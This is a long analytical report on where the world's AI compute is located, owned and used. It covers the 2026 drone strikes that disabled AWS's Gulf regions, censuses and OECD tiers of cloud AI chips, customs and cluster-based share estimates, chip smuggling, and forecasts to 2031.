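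The region broke down when a second zone failed, because AWS and many of its customers had designed for losing only one. AWS's storage service, S3, can survive the complete loss of a zone and ran normally after the first strike. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the update in which AWS reported high failure rates for data going in and out once two zones were down.

Databases had a related problem. Many keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when a majority of the copies, called a quorum, confirm it. Two copies are still a majority if one zone fails. If a second zone fails, there is no way to tell from the last copy whether the others have failed or only lost contact, so the database stops accepting changes to avoid creating conflicting versions. ClickHouse, a database company that ran services in the UAE region, reported that its clusters there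 lost quorum and could take in no new data.

Three zones offer good protection when their failures are independent. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of two or more failing in the same week would be about 0.03%. An attacker removes that independence by aiming at several zones at once. Zones no more than about 100 km apart are all within reach of the same drones.

By 3 March the disruption affected virtual machines, file storage, databases and the console customers use to manage their accounts, according to Pingoru's copy of the AWS updates. The UAE's third zone was still running, but some of its services depended on the other two. Christian reports outages at three large Emirati banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), at the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and at Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app.

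### Moving out, and what AWS could restore

AWS advised customers to move out of both regions and suggested the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Those with backups elsewhere restored them and redirected their users. Others copied out whatever they could still reach. By the evening of 3 March, customers could again save and retrieve new files in the UAE storage service, but full access to older files depended on physical repairs, as a later update in IsDown's collection shows.

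Customers had about three weeks to leave AWS's Bahrain region. MongoDB runs a database service on AWS, and its incident log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), lists a single damaged zone in Bahrain until 25 March. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) dates a new disruption to 24 March, and on 26 March MongoDB told customers that they could no longer modify their Bahrain databases. By 1 April the databases had stopped working, and customers could neither move them nor restore them from backups held in Bahrain. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, describes another strike around the same time.

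Data residency rules made leaving harder. Christian argues that banks, hospitals and government agencies had to either break the law or stay offline, and he expects that governments may have to allow backups abroad. The UAE offered a third option because Microsoft also has cloud regions there. A bank with a working copy in one of those regions could have switched providers without sending data across the border. But it would have had to prepare and pay for that copy before the war, and a second provider in the same country is also at risk from missile attacks.

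At the end of April AWS announced that repairs would take several months. It suspended billing in its Bahrain and UAE regions, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*. In mid-September it gave up on part of the recovery. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that data held only in the first UAE zone to fail are lost and that the whole Bahrain region is effectively offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) gives AWS's explanation that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what its services can withstand.

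AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in early March, according to its notice in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. It said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions and that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure. It promised news on restoring service "in the coming months".

Some customers may not return. ClickHouse moved its UAE users elsewhere and stopped offering the region.

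### Did the war end the Gulf's advantage?

Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the data centres "dual use", meaning that they serve the US military as well as civilians. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks and gave a similar reason, saying that Amazon supported the US military. If that was the real motive, the risk comes partly from the operator's nationality and customers. An American company's region could face it in any country within range of a US adversary, while a Chinese company's region next door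 might not.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war would affect the value of a UAE site. In their short-war case, construction takes six months longer, building costs excluding computer equipment rise by 10%, and insurers charge 0.5% of the capital cost a year. The UAE site is then worth 1.7% less than the American one. In the prolonged case, the delay is one year and both cost increases double. The gap widens to 7.8%, and the UAE falls to sixth place.

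Going from 3.5% ahead of the United States to 7.8% behind is a loss of about 11 percentage points. Judging by the US figures, a year's delay explains roughly half of it, so insurance and building costs explain the rest. Insurance could cost much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose to 5% of the insured value after the fighting began. That is five times the rate in their prolonged case, though insurers may not charge it for long.

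Soliman replies that the attacks did not change what makes the Gulf attractive: state funds that can wait decades for a return, cheap energy, and a location between Europe, Africa and South Asia. He notes that Taiwan built its chip industry under the threat of invasion. He also argues that air defence worked. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 95% of them had hit nothing.

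The remaining 5% is still 403 missiles and drones, and a few were enough to disable two cloud regions. An interception rate that protects a city reasonably well may be too low for a service that stops when two buildings fail. The point about state money is stronger, because the Gulf state provides the capital in many of these projects, which leaves the American partner with less to lose. Soliman concedes that the hyperscalers, which answer to shareholders, tolerate less risk and that some were waiting to see how the war would end.

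The record up to September supports his view that the projects would continue. Work on the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt AI campus went on during the war, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund, and Amazon chose to rebuild.

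But Reuters' sources expect the UAE to replace most of the single campus it had planned near Abu Dhabi with a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors and, for the most sensitive data, space inside mountains. The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, is to stay where it is with added protection. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

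Spreading the campus across several sites makes it harder to destroy, but it suits inference better than frontier training, which needs tightly connected chips. Finding land and power for each site also takes time, and the UAE's advantage over the United States was speed. By the Carnegie figures, a delay of about six months would erase that advantage.

Data centre construction may slow in the United States too. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, cites a poll in which the share of Americans opposed to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data centre projects. Such delays give American companies a reason to keep looking abroad, including in the Gulf, even if insurance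 and concrete cost more there.

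## What AI chips do the regions hold?

Cloud companies don't publish how many AI chips they have in each region, so researchers use the rental catalogues, which show only which types of chip are offered.

### The first census

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first count of this kind, using data from October 2023. They covered six providers (AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and looked for five Nvidia chips. Three were successive flagship models: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, the newest at the time. The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions Nvidia had made for China to get around US export rules, and no provider offered either in any region.

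The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best chip on their territory. They called the 17 countries with A100s or H100s the "Compute North", because those chips were fit for training. All of these countries except China and India were wealthy. In another 13 countries, the best chip available was the V100, which they considered useful mainly for inference. This "Compute South" included Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. They called the rest of the world the "Compute Desert".

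The census classified the UAE, Bahrain and Qatar as part of the Desert, even though they had six cloud regions between them. This was partly because it counted regions that offered only T4s, a cheaper Nvidia chip for inference, as having no AI chips, and because it excluded Google's TPUs.

The researchers also interviewed ten experts, three of them from the cloud companies, but none would or could say how many chips the regions had. They generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so the real gap was probably wider than the map showed.

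### The 2025 count

Hawkins and colleagues repeated the census in 2025 and added three European providers: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine companies represent about 70% of the global market. The table compares the 2025 results, as ITPro reports them, with those of the first census.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
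| – in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| – in China | 27 | 22 |
| – in the EU | 11 | 27 |
| – elsewhere | 41 | 57 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| – fit for training | 17 | 24 |
| – fit for inference only | 13 | 9 |

Seven more countries had chips fit for training, but only three more had any AI chips, so most of the countries that gained training chips already had other AI chips.

The two counts are not fully comparable. In 2023, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, but in the 2025 count, Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips. Providers may have withdrawn the old chips, or the researchers may have changed what they counted. In Africa, only South Africa had AI chips, so Huawei's region in Egypt apparently had none.

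American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The United States hosted 26 of the regions and mainland China 22, so American companies ran at least 61 outside the United States and Chinese companies at least 17 outside mainland China.

AI compute is spread less evenly than cloud regions are. The United States had a fifth of the regions with AI chips in 2025, but 67% of the AI data centre power that *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified worldwide for 2024.

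### The OECD's tiers

The OECD has since automated the count, building on a method that Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues developed for it in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025). The automated count covers Google, Microsoft, AWS, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, but not Huawei. This omission matters most in Africa, where Huawei has two regions.

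The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers.

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300; Amazon Trainium2; Google TPU v6e |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla P4 and P100 |

Zones without any of these chips form a fifth category. A country's score is the share of its zones in each category. Each zone counts toward the category of its best chip, so a country whose only zone offers a single H100 machine scores 100% in the top category.

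Suppose one zone has 50 H100s and another has 50,000. Both are tier 1. If a developer wanted to train a model with 10²⁵ calculations, the amount above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and each H100 sustained 400 trillion calculations a second, about 40% of its peak, training would take six days in the larger zone and 16 years in the smaller one. The smaller zone could be used to fine-tune an existing model or run one to answer users' questions, but it is too slow for training a large model.

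The tiers can rank a zone above another that has more computing power. An A10 does about an eighth as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so a zone with 10,000 A10s has the equivalent of roughly 1,250 H100s. It still gets a lower tier than the zone with 50 H100s, which has one twenty-fifth as much computing power by this measure.

The OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity, which would help to separate the two zones in the example.

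### What AWS and Google offer

The next table applies the OECD's tiers to the two companies' regions in countries that have been getting new capacity. The AWS entries come from cloudonaut's *Worldwide availability of EC2 instance types*, a snapshot from around the end of 2025. The Google entries come from the February 2026 versions of Google Cloud's lists of GPU zones and TPU zones.

| Region | Provider | Best AI chips on offer | Tier |
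|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | AWS | T4, Inferentia | 3 |
| Johannesburg | Google | None | – |
| Bahrain | AWS | T4, Inferentia | 3 |
| UAE | AWS | A10G, L4 | 2 |
| Dammam, Saudi Arabia | Google | L4 | 2 |
| Doha, Qatar | Google | None | – |
| Tel Aviv | AWS and Google | A100 | 1 |
| Mumbai | AWS and Google | H200 | 1 |
| Delhi | Google | H200 | 1 |
| Hyderabad | AWS | None | – |
| Jakarta | AWS | H200 | 1 |
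| Malaysia | AWS | L4 | 2 |
| Thailand | AWS | None | – |
| São Paulo | AWS | H200, Trainium2 | 1 |
| São Paulo | Google | T4 | 3 |
| Santiago, Chile | Google | TPU v6e | 1 |
| Mexico | AWS | None | – |

AWS has pledged more than $5 billion each for its regions in Thailand and Mexico. Both opened in January 2025, and nearly a year later neither offered any AI chips. This is normal for a new AWS region, which starts with a small part of the catalogue. Only nine machine families are available in all 34 regions that cloudonaut lists, and none has an AI chip. AI chips may come later, since Malaysia's region, which opened five months before these two, already had L4s.

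The AI chips available in São Paulo depend on the provider. AWS offers H100s and H200s there, and São Paulo is one of only three AWS regions in the world with Trainium2. Google offers T4s in the same city. According to Spheron, a GPU rental company with an interest in pointing out gaps in its competitors' range, AWS's São Paulo region was still the only place in Latin America to rent an H100 from a large cloud company in November 2026. Google's TPUs are an alternative in Chile, but in only one zone.

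In the Middle East, the number of regions has grown faster than the quality of the chips that AWS and Google rent out there. S&P Global (2026) counted 16 regions in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in February 2026, up from seven in 2021. But neither AWS nor Google offered chips above tier 2 in the Gulf, and since the Iranian strikes the table's AWS entries are a poor guide to what AWS offers there. The table also leaves out Microsoft, which had about 6,800 H100-equivalents in the UAE by November 2025.

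### Chips in Africa

The T4s in AWS's Cape Town region are small chips from 2018 with 16 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on one T4. A model with 70 billion needs at least five and answers slowly, because a T4 does only about a fifteenth as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. A company in Cape Town can run a small chatbot or a speech recogniser on T4s. CloudPrice's *Africa (Cape Town)* lists 491 of AWS's 1,469 machine types in the region, about a third.

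Google's Johannesburg region opened in 2024 and offers even less. In October 2025 Google Cloud listed GPUs as "Not available" in the region's zones. In June 2026 *Google Cloud Platform Regions*, an independent tracker, listed 213 general-purpose machine types in Johannesburg and none with GPUs. Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) found no African zones in Google's TPU list on 9 November. These lists cover machines that customers rent directly. Google publishes separate lists for services such as Vertex AI, where the customer uses a finished model and Google manages the hardware.

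Microsoft's main South African region is in Johannesburg. Data Center Dynamics (2024) describes the other, in Cape Town, as closed since 2021, although it still appears in catalogues. CloudPrice's *South Africa West (Cape Town)* finds about half of Microsoft's machine types there, with some of the largest gaps in the NC and NV families, which have GPUs. The best evidence for Johannesburg is again from Spheron, which reports that no large American provider (it names AWS, Google and Microsoft) lets customers in South Africa rent an H100, H200 or B200 without a special arrangement. That doesn't rule out older chips, and an A100 would be enough to put the Johannesburg region in tier 1.

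The most powerful chips in South Africa may therefore be outside the hyperscalers' regions. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, has 3,000 Nvidia GPUs at a site in the country. The site opened with capacity already committed to governments and large companies, so a count based on public cloud catalogues would miss it. Cassava plans 12,000 GPUs in five African countries. According to Computer Weekly, Nvidia estimated before Cassava started that all of Africa had about 80 of its GPUs. The estimate must leave out older and smaller chips, since AWS probably has more than 80 T4s in Cape Town alone, but it gives an idea of how rare advanced chips were.

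### Training or inference?

It is easier to use a catalogue to rule out training than to prove that it happens. If a region offers nothing better than T4s or L4s, no cloud customer is training a large language model there. H100s make training possible, but companies also use them for inference, and the catalogue doesn't show what customers do with them.

A region's usefulness for training also depends on the type of machine it has, because training requires fast links between chips. Google Cloud recommends several machines for pre-training, the first and longest stage of making a model, including the A3 Ultra, which has H200s. It does not recommend the A3 Edge, even though it has H100s, because its connections to other machines are slower. Mumbai has A3 Edge machines in one zone and A3 Ultra machines in another. The OECD puts both zones in tier 1, but only the second has machines that Google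 recommends for pre-training. Delhi also has the A3 Ultra, so among the newer locations, India is the clearest case of a country where a developer could rent machines suitable for serious training, if there are enough of them.

The newest chips are still mostly in the United States. At the time of cloudonaut's snapshot, AWS offered B200s in three regions, all in the United States, and B300s only in Oregon. Google's two "AI zones", designed for large-scale AI work, are in Iowa and Texas. Its latest TPU was available only in Iowa.

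Lehdonvirta and colleagues had suggested two explanations for the American lead. New chips might take time to reach other markets, in which case the gap would close. Or providers might have put their training capacity in the United States because AI developers were concentrated there early on. Developers elsewhere could then rent that capacity remotely, which would give providers little reason to build more abroad. One of their interviewees said that few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so a provider wants "a few super units" rather than capacity everywhere.

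The later catalogues support both explanations. In October 2023 the six providers offered H100s in nine regions, eight of them in the United States and one in the Netherlands. About two years later AWS alone offered them in 12 regions, including Mumbai, Jakarta and São Paulo. By then, though, American customers could rent two newer generations of chips. A developer training a frontier model has little reason to use H100s in Jakarta when B300s are available in Oregon. The chips in Jakarta are more likely to run finished models for Indonesian users, or to fine-tune models on data that a bank or ministry has to keep in the country.

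## Is AI compute spreading out across the world?

More countries have AI chips than in 2023, but the United States also has a larger share of the world's AI compute than it did then. The stock of chips in other countries is growing fast, but more slowly than the American stock.

### Growth and share

A country's share depends on its own growth and on the world's:

new share = old share × (1 + the country's growth) / (1 + world growth)

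According to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), which covers the data centres of 21 large cloud and internet companies, worldwide capacity grew by 36% in a year. If capacity in a country with 2% of the total grew by 30% over the same year, the country's share would still fall to about 1.9% (2% × 1.30 / 1.36).

A country needs much faster growth to raise its share of the world's AI compute than to raise its share of data centre capacity. Li estimates that the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, an increase of 160%. AI compute grows faster than data centre capacity because new chips do more work per watt and AI chips use a rising share of the power. The table applies the formula to a country that starts with 2% of each.

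| The country's growth in a year | New share of hyperscale capacity (world growth 36%) | New share of AI compute (world growth 160%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 71% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 160% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 200% | 4.4% | 2.3% |

Microsoft had about 6,800 H100-equivalents in the UAE in November 2025 and licences that would bring the total to about 25,800, nearly four times as many. If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, Microsoft would have to install them all within about 17 months, by April 2027, to keep its UAE sites' share of world compute at the November 2025 level. If it takes two years, that share will have fallen by more than 40% despite the added chips.

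### Where the hyperscalers' capacity is

Synergy Research Group has the longest consistent series. Its *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) puts the United States' share of hyperscalers' capacity at 55% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 52% three years earlier. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* puts the share at 54% around the end of 2024.

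A shift of three percentage points in three years is slow, and capacity could still have grown quickly everywhere. If worldwide capacity doubled over the period, American capacity rose by about 112% and capacity in all other countries combined rose by about 88%.

The ranking of individual locations has also shifted toward the United States. Synergy divides the world into markets, each a metropolitan area or a state. The twenty largest hold 60% of the capacity, and in August 2026 only five of them were outside the United States, down from six a year earlier and seven a year before that. The five are Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Dublin and one other market in the Asia-Pacific region. None is in Africa, the Middle East or Latin America. Tokyo and Sydney dropped out in the latest year, though they probably still grew, only more slowly than markets such as Indiana or Tennessee. The next twenty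 markets hold another 19%, and more of those are outside the United States.

Two newer locations, Jakarta and Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, are among Synergy Research Group's high-growth markets. The only growth rate Synergy gives is for Texas, where capacity rose by 71%. Singapore has slipped down the ranking because of local constraints, so part of Johor's growth is probably capacity that companies would otherwise have built in Singapore. That shift helps Malaysia but adds little to Southeast Asia's share.

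The companies' plans suggest that capacity will stay concentrated in the United States. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts almost 1,500 large data centres in the pipeline worldwide, from all kinds of operators. Almost half are in the United States, where they would add about 45 gigawatts. That share is not directly comparable with the 55% figure, which measures capacity rather than the number of sites. By number, the United States has 45% of the data centres already operating, according to an analysis by the credit insurer Allianz Trade, as summarised by The Asset. Synergy expects the country to keep well over half of the world's capacity for the next five years.

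These figures include every kind of server, so a new cloud region in Thailand raises the country's total whether or not it has AI chips. The hyperscale series also covers only 21 companies, so it probably misses much of what state-backed firms such as G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia build for themselves.

### Following the chips through customs

Epoch AI estimates where AI chips go more directly, using customs records of Taiwan's exports and other countries' imports. These records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Epoch AI adds an estimate of the chips that China makes for itself. It published the results in October 2026 and updated them in November.

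Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined, including Japan and all of Europe.

The latest shipments are even more concentrated. The United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the estimates. If the average since 2022 is 72%, the US share must have averaged less than 72% before then. One half-year can be unusual, for example because a few very large American sites took delivery then, but the direction matches Synergy's.

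Customs records are weak evidence of where chips end up, because a chip can cross several borders before anyone switches it on. Factories in one country build servers for data centres in another, and trading hubs re-export hardware. Hong Kong accounts for 11% of world trade in AI-related goods and Singapore for 7%, and much of that is probably on its way elsewhere.

Malaysia shows how large the uncertainty can be. Notebookcheck reports that the country imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024. Regulators and analysts asked whether Malaysian data centres were using them. Nvidia's accounts don't show where the GPUs are used because the company reports sales by the customer's billing address.

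Each shipment between Malaysia and China should appear in both countries' trade statistics, so comparing them offers a partial check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, but it is less than 30% of the value of the GPUs that Malaysia imported from January 2024 through April 2025, so this route could explain only part of the Malaysian boom.

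Estimates of all smuggling into China are larger. Epoch AI estimates 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, or about 2% to 11% of a world stock of 15 million. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That comes to between 0.9 and 2.1 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether the figure includes cooling and other overheads, though it may include most of another year's smuggling. If customs-based estimates credit such chips to the countries they passed through, the rest of the world's true share is well below 18%.

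### Counting the large clusters

Another way is to list individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's dataset of large AI chip clusters, adds up their computing power by country. It estimates that the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's total in March 2025, but that the distribution among countries is still broadly representative.

That may be true for the United States, which has many sites in the data, but it can't be true for a country with only one. Suppose the dataset covers 15% of world compute and a country's only large cluster holds 0.5%. The country appears to have 3.3% of the world's AI compute if the dataset includes that cluster, and none if it doesn't. The few hundred chips that a hyperscaler rents out in a small region may not qualify as a supercomputer.

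The gaps for China differ because little information about its clusters is public. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data through July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound and leaves China out of its chart of clusters planned to 2030.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the US had almost three quarters of advanced AI clusters in May 2025, and that the EU has less than 5% of high-performance AI compute. They add that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe seem to have less computing power together than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. This is consistent with their EU figure, since New Carlisle's roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents are a little under 5% of 15 million H100-equivalents.

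Epoch AI has since built a separate dataset of the largest AI data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the dataset listed more than 60 sites operating or under construction, with the computing power of about 12 million H100s in total. Only three were in China. A list of the biggest sites is bound to favour the United States, but frontier training takes place at sites of this size.

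### Where the measures agree

The table puts the American shares side by side, including two from the counts of cloud regions and of AI power discussed earlier.

| What is counted | American share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions that offer AI chips | 20% | 2025 |
| Data centres, by number | 45% | 2026 |
| Hyperscale capacity | 55% | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Power of AI data centres | 67% | 2024 |
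| Computing power of AI chips shipped | 72% | Since 2022 |
| Large AI clusters | Almost 75% | May 2025 |

The share rises as the measure gets closer to computing power. A count of regions gives Cape Town, which has T4 GPUs, the same weight as Oregon. Measuring capacity accounts for size but not for the kind of server. Only the last two rows compare amounts of AI compute.

The measures also show different trends, for the same reason. The United States had 22% of the cloud regions with AI chips in October 2023 and 20% in 2025. Over roughly the same years, its share of hyperscale capacity rose, and its share of new AI chips most likely rose too. AI chips are spreading to more places while AI compute becomes more concentrated. The number of places matters more for a bank that needs a few GPUs inside the country, but the amount of compute in each place matters more for determining where the world's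 AI compute is.

Estimates differ most for China. The customs method gives it about 10% of AI compute but 18% of chips, because many of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of two million and a share of up to 13%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses a different Epoch AI dataset, on chip ownership, and puts China's share at about 5% in H100-equivalents and 11.5% in gigawatts. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of compute.

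### Who shares the rest

If about 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China, and Europe has around 5%, all other countries have about 13%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different sources. The 13% includes Japan, Canada, Australia and other rich countries, so Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia together have less.

The next round of building will add the most compute in a handful of countries. Europe 2031 lists the largest projects announced outside the United States, China and Europe, each of at least one gigawatt.

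| Country | Announced projects | Total | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW | 5 GW | 21% |
| India | 3 GW, 1 GW, 1 GW | 5 GW | 21% |
| South Korea | 3 GW, 1 GW | 4 GW | 17% |
| Canada | 2.4 GW, 1.2 GW | 3.6 GW | 15% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW, 1 GW, 1 GW | 3.5 GW | 15% |
| Brazil | 1.5 GW, 1 GW | 2.5 GW | 11% |

Two Gulf monarchies account for more than a third of the total. The UAE and India have announced the same amount, but the UAE's is more than a hundred times as high per inhabitant. South Korea is on the list only because of its plans. Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major AI chip cluster operating there, or in Australia or Italy. Australia, Malaysia and Japan are also due to get sites of several hundred megawatts each.

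No African country is on the list, and Africa has gained the least so far. The continent has almost a fifth of the world's people, but Cassava's 3,000 GPUs in South Africa make up 0.02% of the world's AI compute, if each equals one H100. The stalled Kenyan campus might have changed this.

Latin America is a less extreme case because Brazil has AI chips and large plans. But the rest of the region has gained little, and some countries, such as Argentina and Peru, dropped out of the count between 2023 and 2025.

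### A forecast to 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts how AI compute will be divided at the end of 2031, measured in gigawatts of AI data centre capacity. The shares below come from the forecast, and the gigawatt figures are those shares multiplied by its world total of 373 gigawatts.

| Where | Share in 2031 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 255 GW |
| China | 15% | About 56 GW |
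| Europe | Slightly above 5% | About 21 GW |
| All other countries | 11% | About 41 GW |

World capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and, under the forecast, would grow more than twelvefold by 2031. A country that started 2026 with 300 megawatts, or 1% of the total, would need 3.7 gigawatts in 2031 to keep that share. The UAE's whole 5-gigawatt campus, if finished, would be 1.3% of the capacity forecast for 2031.

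AI compute in the countries outside the three large blocs might grow from about 4 gigawatts to 41, if their current share in gigawatts is close to the 13% estimated above. That would be about ten times as much as they have today, but their share of the world total would be no larger.

Europe 2031 bases its world total on a 2025 forecast of 435 gigawatts by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. It lowers that forecast because it expects limits on chip production, above all a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It assumes that growth slows from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. As a check, it estimates that about 700 of these machines could in theory produce enough chips for 780–870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. If half of their time went to AI chips, they could supply enough for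 390–430 gigawatts, a little more than its own lowered forecast requires.

The regional shares rest on weaker evidence. For Europe, the forecast adds up a database of existing and announced AI sites and assumes that companies will build most of them. For China, it adopts the AI Futures Project's expectation of a rising share. For all other countries, its evidence is the list of announcements in the previous table, which totals almost 24 gigawatts, or a little over 6% of the world total. Reaching 11% would require another 17 gigawatts from smaller sites or projects not yet announced. The United States share is whatever remains, so it includes any errors in the other three.

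Europe 2031 concedes that multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe are more likely to fail. If companies built only half of the announced 24 gigawatts and nothing replaced the rest, the other countries' share would fall from 11% to about 8%. Faster growth in chip production would also lower their share, unless some of the extra chips went to those countries.

The forecast would underestimate the share of compute outside the United States if American construction slowed and companies that couldn't get power at home took their chips abroad.

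### What if the companies had stayed at home?

The shares don't show how much of these countries' AI compute is there because of the hyperscalers' regional investment. That depends on where the chips would have gone without that investment.

Europe 2031 argues that chip factories already run close to their limits, so building in one place leaves fewer chips for another and hardly changes the world total. In its alternative scenario, Europe triples its share to 15% by 2031, and about nine of the ten extra percentage points come from the United States. By the same logic, GPUs installed in Jakarta might otherwise have gone to the United States.

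This holds only if chips are the scarcest input. If a site in Virginia has to wait two years for a grid connection, chips meant for it may sit in a warehouse, and sending them to a site abroad that already has power would get them running sooner. Regional investment would then increase the world's working AI compute, at least for a while, as well as move some of it.

Local data centre companies and state-backed firms also buy AI chips, and some might have bought more if no hyperscaler had built in their country. If they would have bought as many as the hyperscaler did, its region changed who runs the chips but not how many the country has.

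Nobody can observe these alternatives. Comparing countries that got a cloud region with similar countries that did not would overstate the regions' effect, because companies choose places where demand is already growing and power is available. Those countries would probably have gained AI compute anyway. A better test would need the number of chips by company, country and year. Customs records show the country but not the company that ends up running the chips, and companies report their worldwide spending but rarely their chips by country.

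Spending puts a rough limit on how much these regions can spread out AI compute. The commitments by Microsoft, AWS and Google that can be spread over definite periods come to about $13 billion a year, or about 2% of the roughly $590 billion that the three parent companies expected to spend in 2026. The list leaves out several countries and much leased space, but even if the true regional figure is twice as high, it is less than 5%. A small part of that money can still pay for most of the AI chips in a country that starts with almost none.

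## Who owns, operates and uses the chips?

A hyperscaler that opens a region abroad usually owns the chips it installs there. The host country gains AI compute on its territory, but ownership of the world's chips hardly changes. American companies own most of them, and the five largest have been increasing their share.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI infers ownership from sales. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have supplied, then divides them among the buyers. In the easy cases, it assigns all of Google's TPUs through 2025 to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group.

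Nvidia's chips are harder to trace because the company has many customers and rarely names them. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. These shares add up to nearly 60%, rather than about half, because some of Nvidia's statements leave out Meta.

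The next step is to convert revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies, so a dollar buys them more. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is:

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

If they have half the market and get a 10% discount, their share of chips is about 1.06 times their share of revenue (0.95 / 0.90).

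The total for the five companies is more reliable than the split among them, because Nvidia's statements constrain the total, while most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025.

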